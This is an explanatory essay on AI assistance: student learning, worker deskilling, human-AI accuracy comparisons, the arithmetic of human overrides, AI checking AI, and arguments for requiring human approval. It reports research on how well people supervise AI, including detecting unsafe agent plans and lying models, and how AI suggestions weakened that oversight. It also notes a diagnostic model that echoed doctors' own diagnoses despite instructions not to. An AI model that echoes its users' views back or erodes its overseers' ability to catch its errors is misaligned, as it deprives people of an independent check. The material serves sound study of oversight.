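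In an experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults solved logic puzzles, and some could accept a small penalty to have an AI reveal part of the solution. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference. The timing of requests therefore seems to matter, but participants chose when to ask, and the differences between the randomly assigned groups were weak.

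The Tennessee trial shows that making AI withhold answers is not enough. A student who wants to avoid thinking can get the answer from an ordinary chatbot or simply not open the AI tutor.

**Supervision of students.** Having a teacher in the room makes students practise, but the AI also has to be built into what they practise. The gains in Sierra Leone and in the 19 universities are consistent with a benefit from supervision, as is a trial in India in which a chatbot was not the main feature. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports that protected and supervised time on Khan Academy raised its use from 7 to 47 minutes a week and maths scores by almost half an SD. But supervision doesn't distinguish Sierra Leone from Tennessee, where students also practised in compulsory sessions with a teacher present.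 In Sierra Leone the lesson consisted of using the tutor, while in Tennessee the tutor was an optional aid alongside the exercise.

Strömberg and colleagues argue that short experiments underestimate the harm, because entrance exam scores took two years to reach their lowest point. That may be true of copied homework, but the length of follow-up cannot explain why some studies find gains and others losses. Losses appeared within minutes in Turkey, and gains lasted a whole term at the 19 universities. Nobody has randomly assigned students to ordinary chatbot use for two years, the evidence schools would most like to have.

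People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, and this could account for some of the loss in China. It cannot account for all the negative results, because the Turkish and American experiments assigned people at random. However, random trials usually put students in a room with a set task, so they show how AI can affect learning under those conditions, while the Chinese data show what students did with AI when nobody told them how to use it.

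Students' prior knowledge may also matter. Currie had worried that learners cannot spot a chatbot's errors, and *Verified, not generated* (2026) develops a similar idea. It uses the term "judgement burden" for the expertise a learner needs to tell good output from bad, and predicts that strong students will gain most when students carry this burden themselves. Consistent with this prediction, a student in Sierra Leone one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while a student one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. In China, high achievers lost more than others. The two results are compatible if strong students learn more from a tutor and also lose more when they skip their homework.

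### Do workers lose skills too?

Most of this research is about students, who are supposed to be learning. Employers mainly want the work done, and if AI does it well, they may not care whether the employee learned anything. They have more reason to care if the employee has to check the AI's work.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to learn an unfamiliar library of ready-made code and randomly gave some of them AI to help. Contractor and Reyes report that those with AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. According to Wu and colleagues, they were worse at understanding concepts, reading code, and finding and fixing errors. Programmers who asked the AI to explain its code did better than those who handed it the task or kept asking it to fix their errors, but they chose how to use it, so the difference may have other causes. The experiment was small and tested how well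 people learned something new, so it does not show that experienced programmers forget what they already know.

Evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after several centres introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths. According to Trattner, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

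If AI caused this, the harm is serious, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish the cause. The patients examined without AI may have changed, for instance because doctors used AI for those at highest risk and the remaining patients had fewer growths. Heavier workloads or new staff could also explain the result. A better study would follow centres that had no AI over the same months and randomly assign which patients doctors examined with it.

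Loss of skill through disuse is a familiar problem. Trattner cites a 2014 study of airline pilots by Casner and colleagues, which found that lack of practice in automated cockpits had most hurt the pilots' thinking skills, such as navigating and recalling procedures.

Other studies of workers found no loss of skill, or a gain. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which senior patent lawyers, but not junior ones, did better work without AI after using an AI drafting assistant. Perhaps the senior lawyers could tell which parts of a draft were good and learn from them, which would fit the idea of a judgement burden. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found signs that customer-support staff learned from AI suggestions, and Karny and colleagues (2024), whom Trattner cites, detected no change in skill after people used AI in a decision-making task. Deskilling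 is a real possibility in some jobs, but these results are too mixed to show that AI generally makes workers less skilled.

### The skill needed to check

Where skills do fade, supervision suffers in particular, because people often need the same skills to do a task and to notice when someone else has done it badly. A programmer who approves an AI's code has to read it and find the bugs, and these are among the skills that were weaker in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. A doctor who supervises an AI during a colonoscopy has to see the growths it misses. Bainbridge's irony is that operators lose the skills they need to take over from a machine. Here the loss matters even before anyone has to take over, because the person checking the AI gets worse at it while everything appears to be running normally.

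A hospital might not notice its doctors losing skill, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose doctors find 70 of every 100 growths on their own, an AI finds 90, and doctors spot 5 of the 10 it misses. Together they find 95. After some years, the doctors can find only 60 alone and spot only 4 of the AI's 10 misses, so together they find 94. The hospital's results have barely changed and are still far better than before it had AI. But if the software fails for a week, doctors will miss 40 of every 100 growths instead of 30. If an update makes the AI miss 30 growths instead of 10, doctors who still spot 40% of its misses will find 12 of them, when they would once have found 15.

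The example also shows that a loss of skill can be worth accepting. Patients at this hospital are better off with the AI and doctors whose skills have declined than they were with more skilled doctors alone, as long as the AI keeps working. The case for preserving skills is strongest where a system can fail without warning or often has to handle unusual cases, and where the person has to find errors that the system doesn't flag.

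Some checks survive the loss of a skill, such as looking up whether a cited court decision exists.

Hardly any studies have directly measured whether using AI makes people worse at catching errors. Trattner describes one that comes close. In Rani and colleagues (2026), people judged claims with an AI's help over four weeks. They were more accurate while they had help. Over the four weeks, their accuracy without AI at the start of each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using it fell. The study had no group without AI, so the fall may have had another cause, such as boredom. Trattner proposes a stricter test that would randomly assign people to one of four groups: seeing the AI's verdict first, seeing the evidence and judging for themselves first, practising without AI, or getting no practice. Everyone would then judge new claims some time later.

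Employers and teachers can easily overrate someone they have only seen work with AI. Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle phase of their puzzle experiment to predict how they would do without help in the final phase. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who had not.

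## Is a person with AI more accurate than AI alone?

A person with AI is usually not more accurate than AI alone if the AI is already more accurate than the person. People tend to do better with AI than without it, but they often do worse than the AI would have done alone. This is the strongest evidence against keeping a human in the loop for the sake of accuracy. The next section covers other reasons to require a human, such as accountability.

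### A review of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

People can be more accurate with an AI's help than on their own, yet less accurate than the AI alone. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's predictions, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The same researchers used the same set-up, with an equally accurate AI, to test people on photographs of birds. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

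The other experiments followed the same pattern on average. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46 SD. When the AI alone did better, the combination did 0.54 SD worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be so, but a better AI also leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change to wrong ones.

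The type of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 SD when people chose from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 SD when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, so the gain could be due to chance, but it is more relevant than the loss to someone drafting a report with a chatbot.

In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a human in the loop does. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no detectable difference. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either alone, but this could be chance.

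The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI systems were much weaker than current chatbots. As AI improves, there will be more tasks that it does better alone. The comparison also assumes someone knows in advance whether the person or the AI is better. A company that doesn't know could reasonably use both, since the combination at least tends to beat people alone.

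### Two trials with the same six cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial mentioned earlier, in which 50 American doctors did about as well without GPT-4 as with it. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on the six cases without a doctor, and it scored 92%, compared with 76% for the doctors who used it.

All 22 doctors whose records survived had consulted the chatbot. But they wrote their own questions, and 9 of the 25 doctors in the chatbot group had used such a tool at most once before the trial. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts and gave GPT-4 each case in full. Many doctors may therefore never have seen the answers that scored 92%. If so, the trial shows how well doctors could get answers from a chatbot in 2023, rather than how well they would have reviewed its finished work.

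The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. Graders gave points for listing evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and none for blanks. A chatbot fills in every box within seconds, while a doctor with about ten minutes per case may leave some empty. GPT-4's score comes from only three runs through the six cases, and its lead over doctors without AI could be from 2 to 30 points.

*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a second trial by some of the same researchers, kept the same cases and scoring but changed how doctors used the AI. Seventy doctors pasted each case into a customised version of GPT-4, which made its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's and criticised both. Some doctors saw the AI's answer before giving their own, while the others answered on their own first and could then revise.

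| | First trial, ordinary GPT-4 (medians) | Second trial, customised GPT-4 (means) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with AI | 76% | 85% if they saw the AI's answer first, 82% if they answered first |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

The doctors gained 7 to 10 points this time, so the poor result in the first trial was probably due in large part to how doctors used the chatbot. But the AI alone still had the highest average. Its lead over the doctors using it could be due to chance, as could the difference between consulting it first and consulting it second. There is no sign that the doctors improved the AI's answers.

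Among the doctors who answered first, revising their answers raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The drops were also smaller than the gains, and all but one were a single point out of four. Revising therefore helped these doctors overall, but this AI was usually right. The trial in Pakistan with planted errors shows how much worse doctors do when the AI is wrong.

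The doctors also influenced the AI, even though the researchers had told it to disregard their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's first diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% when it had not. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a conclusion may therefore get their own opinion back instead of an independent one.

### Microsoft's 304 hard cases

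AI systems have since moved further ahead of doctors on written cases. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Microsoft AI announced the system in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). It uses AI models to simulate a panel of doctors. It chooses what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and updates its diagnosis as the results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

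EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes a test of Microsoft's MAI-DxO on 304 complex cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine and a second group of more ordinary emergency cases. MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases. Doctors found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

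None of these scores is for doctors using the system, but they show the most a doctor could add. On the complex cases, correcting every one of the system's errors would raise accuracy by 17 points, while always replacing its answer with the doctor's own would lower accuracy by 47 points. To help, the doctor would have to leave most answers alone and pick out the few that are wrong, which is difficult for someone who finds the right diagnosis about a third of the time.

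The 36% figure probably makes doctors look worse than they are in practice. The participants were generalists working alone, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out, and a hospital would normally send such puzzling patients to specialists. This caveat applies less to the emergency cases, which were more typical.

### What simulated cases leave out

In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient, decided which findings matter and described them clearly. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases skipped this work, which is a core part of diagnosis, and that the format may favour AI models trained on similar text. Microsoft's simulation is more demanding because the system has to ask for information, but the answers come from a case file, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand the question. In the British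 study of patients by Bean and colleagues, models were much better at naming relevant conditions from a full description than in conversation with a person.

Published cases also have a known answer, whereas many real patients have nothing serious, have two illnesses at once, or never receive a definite diagnosis. Simulations also cannot show whether patients got better.

Some of these gaps are closing. In another *Science* study, from April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on actual cases from the hospital's emergency department. The model matched and often outperformed doctors (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients*, 2026). It gave the correct or a very close diagnosis in 67% of early emergency cases (Rock-Torcivia, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose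 ER patients more accurately than physicians*, 2026). However, the hospital had already treated these patients, so its staff had gathered the information that the model used.

A doctor may therefore contribute more by examining the patient than by approving the AI's diagnosis. Microsoft's next study could test this. EconoTimes reports that patients at Beth Israel will talk to MAI-DxO directly, while doctors assess the same patients independently.

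### Counting corrections and spoiled answers

Average scores don't show which questions people and AI each get right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this using 35,613 judgements collected from 416 people in July and August 2026. The 3,957 questions came from eight sets of tasks that resemble supervising AI, such as judging whether an agent's plan is unsafe, a model is lying, or a factual claim is true. At least three people answered each question, and the researchers counted the most common answer as the human one.

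They define the opportunity, Ω (omega), as the share of questions where the human is right and the AI is wrong, and the risk, R, as the share where the human is wrong and the AI is right. The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and for people working without help.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 49.8% | 12.7% (Ω) | 62.5% |
| Human wrong | 15.5% (R) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
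| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The AI alone is right 65.3% of the time. Always replacing its answer with the human one gains Ω and loses R:

$$65.3 + 12.7 - 15.5 = 62.5$$

Someone who could always pick the right answer when either side had it would gain Ω and lose nothing:

$$65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0$$

A perfect choice between two mediocre sources would cut the error rate from about 35% to 22%. That choice is difficult because, when exactly one of the two is right, it is the human 45% of the time, which is nearly even odds.

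Shi and colleagues tried to automate the choice between the person's answer and the model's, mostly by comparing how confident each was. They tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. This is partly because the model's confidence is a weak guide to whether it is right. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence only 73% of the time.

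### How help from the AI made people less useful

Other participants answered the same questions with AI help. In one version, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. These suggestions barely changed overall accuracy, but they changed which questions people got right.

| | No help | With suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |
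| Human accuracy where the AI was right | 76% | 84% |
| Human accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Ω | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| R | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Accuracy with a perfect choice | 78.0% | 72.4% |

People agreed with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors.

Offering alternatives rarely helped people notice when the model's top answer was wrong, though that was its purpose. In the lie-detection questions where the top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time, less often than if they had picked at random.

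In another version, Google's Gemini divided each task into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On a set of questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, leaving people little to do except review its work.

The results for unsafe plans matter most for supervision. People recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with the divided tasks. Both kinds of help made people better at recognising safe plans. They also raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when it is fair to treat groups of people differently.

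These percentages may not hold elsewhere. The participants were online workers without special expertise, and a vote among three of them differs from one supervisor's judgment. The researchers chose questions that are hard for models, rejecting tasks where a test model scored 70% or more, so Ω would be smaller in ordinary use. They also call the comparisons between people with and without help observational, because they have no record of assigning participants at random.

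The suggestions people saw may have been worse than the AI answers in the table. On two sets of tasks, the model that produced the table's answers could search the web, but the model that made the suggestions could not. One of these sets was factual questions, where suggestions lowered human accuracy by 26 points. Some people working without suggestions had probably looked the answers up, while those with suggestions chose from the list, but nobody recorded who searched. These differences don't easily explain why people missed more of the unsafe plans.

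### When does a power to override help?

A supervisor with the power to override an AI improves accuracy only if the errors they correct outnumber the right answers they spoil. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the supervisor replaces with right ones, and $s$ the share of its right answers that the supervisor replaces with wrong ones. Accuracy with the supervisor is

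$$a + c(1-a) - sa$$

so the supervisor helps only if $c(1-a)$ is greater than $sa$.

Suppose a supervisor corrects 40% of the AI's errors but changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers as the AI improves. The last column gives the share of right answers this supervisor could make wrong before adding more errors than they correct.

| AI accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change | Break-even share spoiled |
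|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 70 | +50 | 17% |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 0 | 10% |
| 90% | 40 | 90 | −50 | 4.4% |
| 99% | 4 | 99 | −95 | 0.4% |

The supervisor is equally skilled in every row. They prevent 50 mistakes when the AI is right 70% of the time, but increase the number of mistakes from 10 to 105 when it is right 99% of the time. A company that upgrades its AI without changing its approval process could therefore make its results worse, even if no one becomes careless.

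A real supervisor would probably override a better AI less often. They would then change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but they might also correct fewer errors, and a supervisor who never overrides the AI has no effect on accuracy.

The kind of check matters more than how often the supervisor intervenes. A paralegal who looks up every case in a brief will hardly ever declare a real case fake, so $s$ is close to zero and the check helps even if 99% of the citations are real. A doctor who replaces the AI's diagnosis with a hunch is more likely to reject a correct answer.

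The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a pharmacist holds back ten correct prescriptions for an hour to stop one fatal overdose, accuracy falls but patients are better off.

### Why a less accurate person can still be useful

Suppose an AI answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly and a person answers 80. If the person also gets the AI's five missed questions wrong, choosing between their answers can't improve on the AI's score. But if the person gets four of those five right, always choosing the correct answer when either has it would give a score of 99, even though the person is much less accurate overall.

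That person would also be wrong on 19 questions that the AI got right. Letting them override the AI whenever they disagreed would make the results much worse, since it would spoil 19 answers to correct four. It would be better to send the 23 or 24 disputed questions to an expert, who would then have the chance to correct four of the AI's five errors by reviewing about a quarter of the questions.

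A person with AI can be more accurate than AI alone only if the person's errors differ from the AI's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the AI's help made their errors more alike. The correlation between two sources' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the sources always fail on the same questions. Based on the tables above, the correlation between human errors and Sonnet's was about 0.39 without help and 0.62 with suggested answers.

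### A second AI as the checker

AI models tend to fail on the same questions. This is a weakness of having a second AI check the first one's work, although a second AI would be faster and cheaper for a company than hiring people. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's on questions set aside for testing. The correlation between a model's errors and those of people working without help was 0.41.

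If an AI and its checker are each right 65% of the time, the AI gets 350 of 1,000 questions wrong. The checker would answer about 134 of those correctly with a correlation of 0.41, but only about 91 with a correlation of 0.60. The study's results are similar. Always choosing the right answer when either Sonnet or Gemini had it would have given 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% when choosing between people and either model.

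People lose this advantage if they read the AI's suggestions first. In this study, their correlation with Sonnet was then 0.62, about the same as that of Gemini, another AI.

The comparison also depends on people and models being about equally accurate, as they were here. On Microsoft's complex cases, where generalist doctors were right 36% of the time, a second strong AI system might correct more errors than a doctor would, even if it shared many of the first system's mistakes. The study by Shi and colleagues covers one pair of models answering questions independently. It doesn't test an AI that inspects another's reasoning, or one that might share fewer of the other's errors because it has access to different information, such as a medical record or a legal database.

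AI could also decide which questions need a person. The researchers had a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, read each question and either answer it or send it to a person. They gave it detailed rules based on where people had outperformed AI in an earlier study. On average, this arrangement scored about a point lower than the model answering every question itself, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns from the earlier study apparently did not carry over to the new tasks.

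## What are the arguments for requiring a human, and do they hold?

The main arguments for requiring a human are that people catch errors, that somebody must answer for a decision, that those affected deserve a hearing, and that society needs people who can still do the work. All four are good reasons to involve people, but they mostly don't show that a person must approve every output.

In one example of human approval, Nevada's employment department planned to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025). The AI would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would either sign the ruling or revise it, and the department would investigate any disagreement. The department aimed to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

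### People catch errors

| Step in the argument | Objection |
|---|---|
| AI makes mistakes. | None. |
| People who review its output catch the mistakes. | They miss many, and they change some right answers to wrong ones. |
| So a person should review every output. | This follows only if the corrections are worth more than the new mistakes and the time spent. |

The weak argument for requiring a human is that people catch the AI's mistakes. Trained doctors followed many of the errors planted in a chatbot's advice. In the pooled experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

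Older prediction tools give similar results. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites studies in which probation officers could override a tool that predicts reoffending, and their overrides made the predictions less accurate. Huq also points to American federal courts, where judges gained more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. The sentencing example is weaker because there is no correct sentence to compare with, and a formula can be consistently too harsh.

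The argument holds where a check is reliable, as when a paralegal looks up each case cited in a brief. It fails for the Nevada referee, who could hardly read a long transcript in five minutes. A referee with doubts would also have a reason to sign anyway, because disagreeing with the AI would mean rewriting the ruling and facing an investigation.

### Somebody must answer for the decision

| Step in the argument | Objection |
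|---|---|
| Somebody must answer for a consequential decision. | None. |
| A model cannot. | True, but the organisation that uses it can. |
| The person who approves the output can. | This is fair only if that person had real control over the result. |
| So a person must approve every output. | Someone can answer for a whole system without approving each output. |

Being accountable for a decision means explaining it, correcting it, paying for the damage and, if necessary, accepting punishment. A model can produce an explanation but cannot do any of the rest, which is why Cotton and colleagues would not name ChatGPT as an author.

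In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest the machine often takes the blame for failures they could not fully control. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that a crumple zone protects the driver and the blamed operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. He should then have pushed it down, but he kept pulling up, and the controls gave the other pilot no sign of this. The stall warning also stopped when the angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings, and it started again whenever a pilot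 correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports led with the pilots' failure to understand what was happening.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Soon afterwards the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

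Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the software. The machine's operators could not see the fault, and investigators had already traced the problem to the manufacturer by the time the story came out, nearly two years after the first overdose.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often it applies, and they concern public blame more than legal liability. The operators also had some control, though it was limited. The Air France pilots had enough time and information to recover, and police believed the Uber driver had been streaming a television show. Even if the operators were partly at fault, they could still have taken blame that belonged to others.

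Control is a good test of whether the person who signs should be held responsible. It was fair to hold Stephen Aarons, the lawyer in the New Mexico murder appeal, responsible because he chose to use ChatGPT, could have read the transcript, and signed the brief as his own work. A Nevada referee would have less control, since they would choose neither the software nor the five minutes for review. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) adds that having a second AI check the first would not solve this, because a person who relies on an unverified checker is certifying something they have not reviewed.

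In many cases it is better to hold the organisation responsible than an individual, because the organisation picks the system, sets the workload and has the money to pay compensation. The insurance clerk in the earlier example stopped checking too soon because customers bore much of the loss. If the company had to pay for all of it, it would have a reason to keep the checks going and give the clerk time for them.

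This works only if injured people notice the error and can make a claim. Large organisations can also divide responsibility among so many people that no one is held accountable. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, calls this "the problem of many hands". One remedy is to name a senior manager who is accountable for the system's results and has the power to change it or turn it off. This makes a human responsible without requiring one to approve each letter.

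### People deserve a hearing

| Step in the argument | Objection |
|---|---|
| People are owed reasons for decisions that seriously affect them, and a chance to reply. | Governments make many such decisions without giving reasons. |
| Only a person can give reasons and listen. | Software can do some of this, and people often do it badly. |
| So a person must make or approve every decision. | An appeal to a person afterwards may be enough. |

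Huq rejects a right to a human decision, at least for the high-volume government decisions that software can make well, but begins with a case that seems to strongly support one. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance as a result. No one discovered the mistake until one conscientious official looked into it.

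Huq argues, in part, that dealing with a human is not always more dignified than dealing with a machine. An applicant for benefits may have to discuss personal failings with a hurried stranger who may dislike them, and some people would prefer a form on a screen. This is a good reason to let applicants choose, but not to deny a human to those who want one.

Huq suspects that what remains is little more than a preference for dealing with a person, which could fade as people get used to machines. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, suggests that the public may eventually call for decisions by AI. Even so, public preferences matter in a democracy. Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the things that have justified new human rights in practice, along with moral claims and analysis of the problem.

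Huq was also writing about tools that mostly produce scores. A language model can read an applicant's letter and reply to each point in it, which weakens the claim that only a person can listen. But the reply could be fluent and wrong, and the applicant often couldn't tell.

For errors like the one in Taylor's case, an appeal is probably better than having a human approve the decision in advance. An official reviewing the computer's refusal would see the same false record that the computer used. Taylor knew the record was false and could have said so in an appeal.

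Huq has doubts about appeals too. People with weak and strong cases alike will appeal, and money and education may determine who does. Reviewers will also make mistakes.

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100 | 900 |
| Appeals | 20 | 45 |
| Refusals reversed | 16 | 9 |

The appeals correct 16 errors and create 9 new ones. At three hours each, the 65 appeals take 195 hours, while reviewing all 1,000 claims with the same care would take 3,000. The appeals do some good, but 84 people who should have received benefits still have none, most of them because they never appealed. An office could reach more of them by explaining each refusal plainly and making it easy to appeal.

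Huq also argues that new reasons often cannot change a decision, because the law fixes in advance which facts count. That argument applies to an applicant who wants an exception to the rules, but not to Taylor, whose problem was that one of the facts was false. For flawed systems, Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with audits and better data in place of case-by-case review. This would help more people than one successful appeal. But an office may not know that its data are bad until someone complains, so it needs individual review as well. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) likewise proposes a right to contest individual decisions in addition to regulation of the system.

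An appeal is no substitute for human review before the decision when the harm is immediate or permanent. An appeal can restore a benefit with back pay, but it cannot undo an operation or a drone strike, and even a temporary refusal of benefits can make someone lose their home.

Some decisions may require a person because of what they are about. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They object to the common argument that machines should decide because human judgement is so poor. Huq partly agrees, and would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical element, so the disagreement is mainly over how many decisions have one. For example, whether an applicant had a good reason to quit their job is partly a moral question, while whether they earned less than a fixed limit is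 a question of fact.

### People are a reserve

| Step in the argument | Objection |
|---|---|
| AI can fail suddenly, or repeat one error everywhere. | None. |
| People can take over, and their errors differ from the AI's. | They need practice without AI, and they must judge before they see its answer. |
| So a person should approve every output. | Approval provides neither of these. |

Flight 447 had people in the cockpit to take over from the autopilot when needed. Two of its three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots monitor systems more than they fly by hand. Elish cites a journalist who suggests that loss of skill was a main reason the pilots could not recover. If that is right, years of supervising the autopilot had not prepared them to fly without it.

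The number of skilled people needed depends on how much work they would have to take over. Let $u$ be the share of cases that cannot wait during a failure, $r$ the number a person can handle in a week, and $p$ the number each must do without AI every week to stay in practice. The share of cases that people must handle without AI in normal times is

$$u \times \frac{p}{r}$$

Suppose an AI reads 10,000 scans a week for a group of hospitals, and a tenth of them are urgent. A radiologist can read 200 a week, so five could cover the urgent scans if the AI failed. If each must read 50 a week without AI to stay in practice, the five would read 250 between them, or 2.5% of the total. Covering every scan would take 50 radiologists, who would need to read 25% of the total without AI. The hospitals would also need extra people to cover holidays, and trainees to replace those who retire. The hardest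 number to find is how much practice each radiologist needs. Even the colonoscopy study, which suggested that doctors' skills had declined, does not show how much practice would have prevented the decline.

The other danger is that one widely used model makes the same mistake everywhere. In a 2021 mathematical model of what they call algorithmic monoculture, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that employers competing for the same applicants can make worse hires overall if they all use one algorithm, even when it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

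The effect on applicants can be larger still. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three would reject only one good applicant in 1,000. If they all switch to the same AI, and it wrongly rejects 5%, each employer makes half as many mistakes, but all three reject the same 50 good applicants in 1,000. The real difference would be smaller, because interviewers share prejudices, which makes their mistakes related too.

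Having a recruiter approve the AI's choices would do little about this. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who saw an AI's suggestions first made more of the same mistakes as the AI. It would be better for recruiters to judge some applicants without seeing the AI's ranking. It might also help if companies used different models, though models tend to fail on the same questions.

### The case against requiring a human everywhere

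The arguments so far suggest that a universal requirement would often achieve little. In a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green argues that such a requirement can also do harm. If people cannot supervise a system as a policy expects, the policy makes a flawed system look safe and helps an agency adopt it. When the system fails, the policy also shifts responsibility from the agency and the software's maker to the employee who approved the result.

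Green proposes that institutions justify a system before they use it, including with evidence that the planned supervision works. An essay from the think tank Chatham House similarly proposes that an organisation first weigh the context, possible harms and possible gains to decide whether to use AI at all. The organisation would then choose how much of the decision to automate, from all of it to none.

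This seems better than assuming that a signature makes a system safe. But an organisation that wants to use a system will probably write a favourable justification, and a software update can make even an honest one out of date. Someone independent would therefore have to review the justification more than once.

The best defence of a universal rule is that it is simple, so a company cannot escape it by claiming that its system is unusually good. But a simple rule is also easy to satisfy on paper. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that European data protection law in effect requires human review of some automated decisions without saying how to judge the quality of that review.

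**Harm from delay.** Human review can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose ten referees have 300 hours a week between them to review a backlog of 3,000 unemployment claims. At three hours a claim, clearing the backlog takes 30 weeks, during which people who qualify may be unable to pay their rent. At five minutes a claim, it takes less than a week. If the AI's drafts are good, the delay could do more harm than the errors that the longer review prevents.

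Replacing an accurate tool with human judgment can make results worse. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at predicting which homes had defective water pipes. Huq recounts that the city stopped using it in 2018 under pressure from residents, and that after people took over the decisions, crews found defective pipes far less often. The residents' wish for control was understandable, but it led crews to dig up more sound pipes for each defective one.

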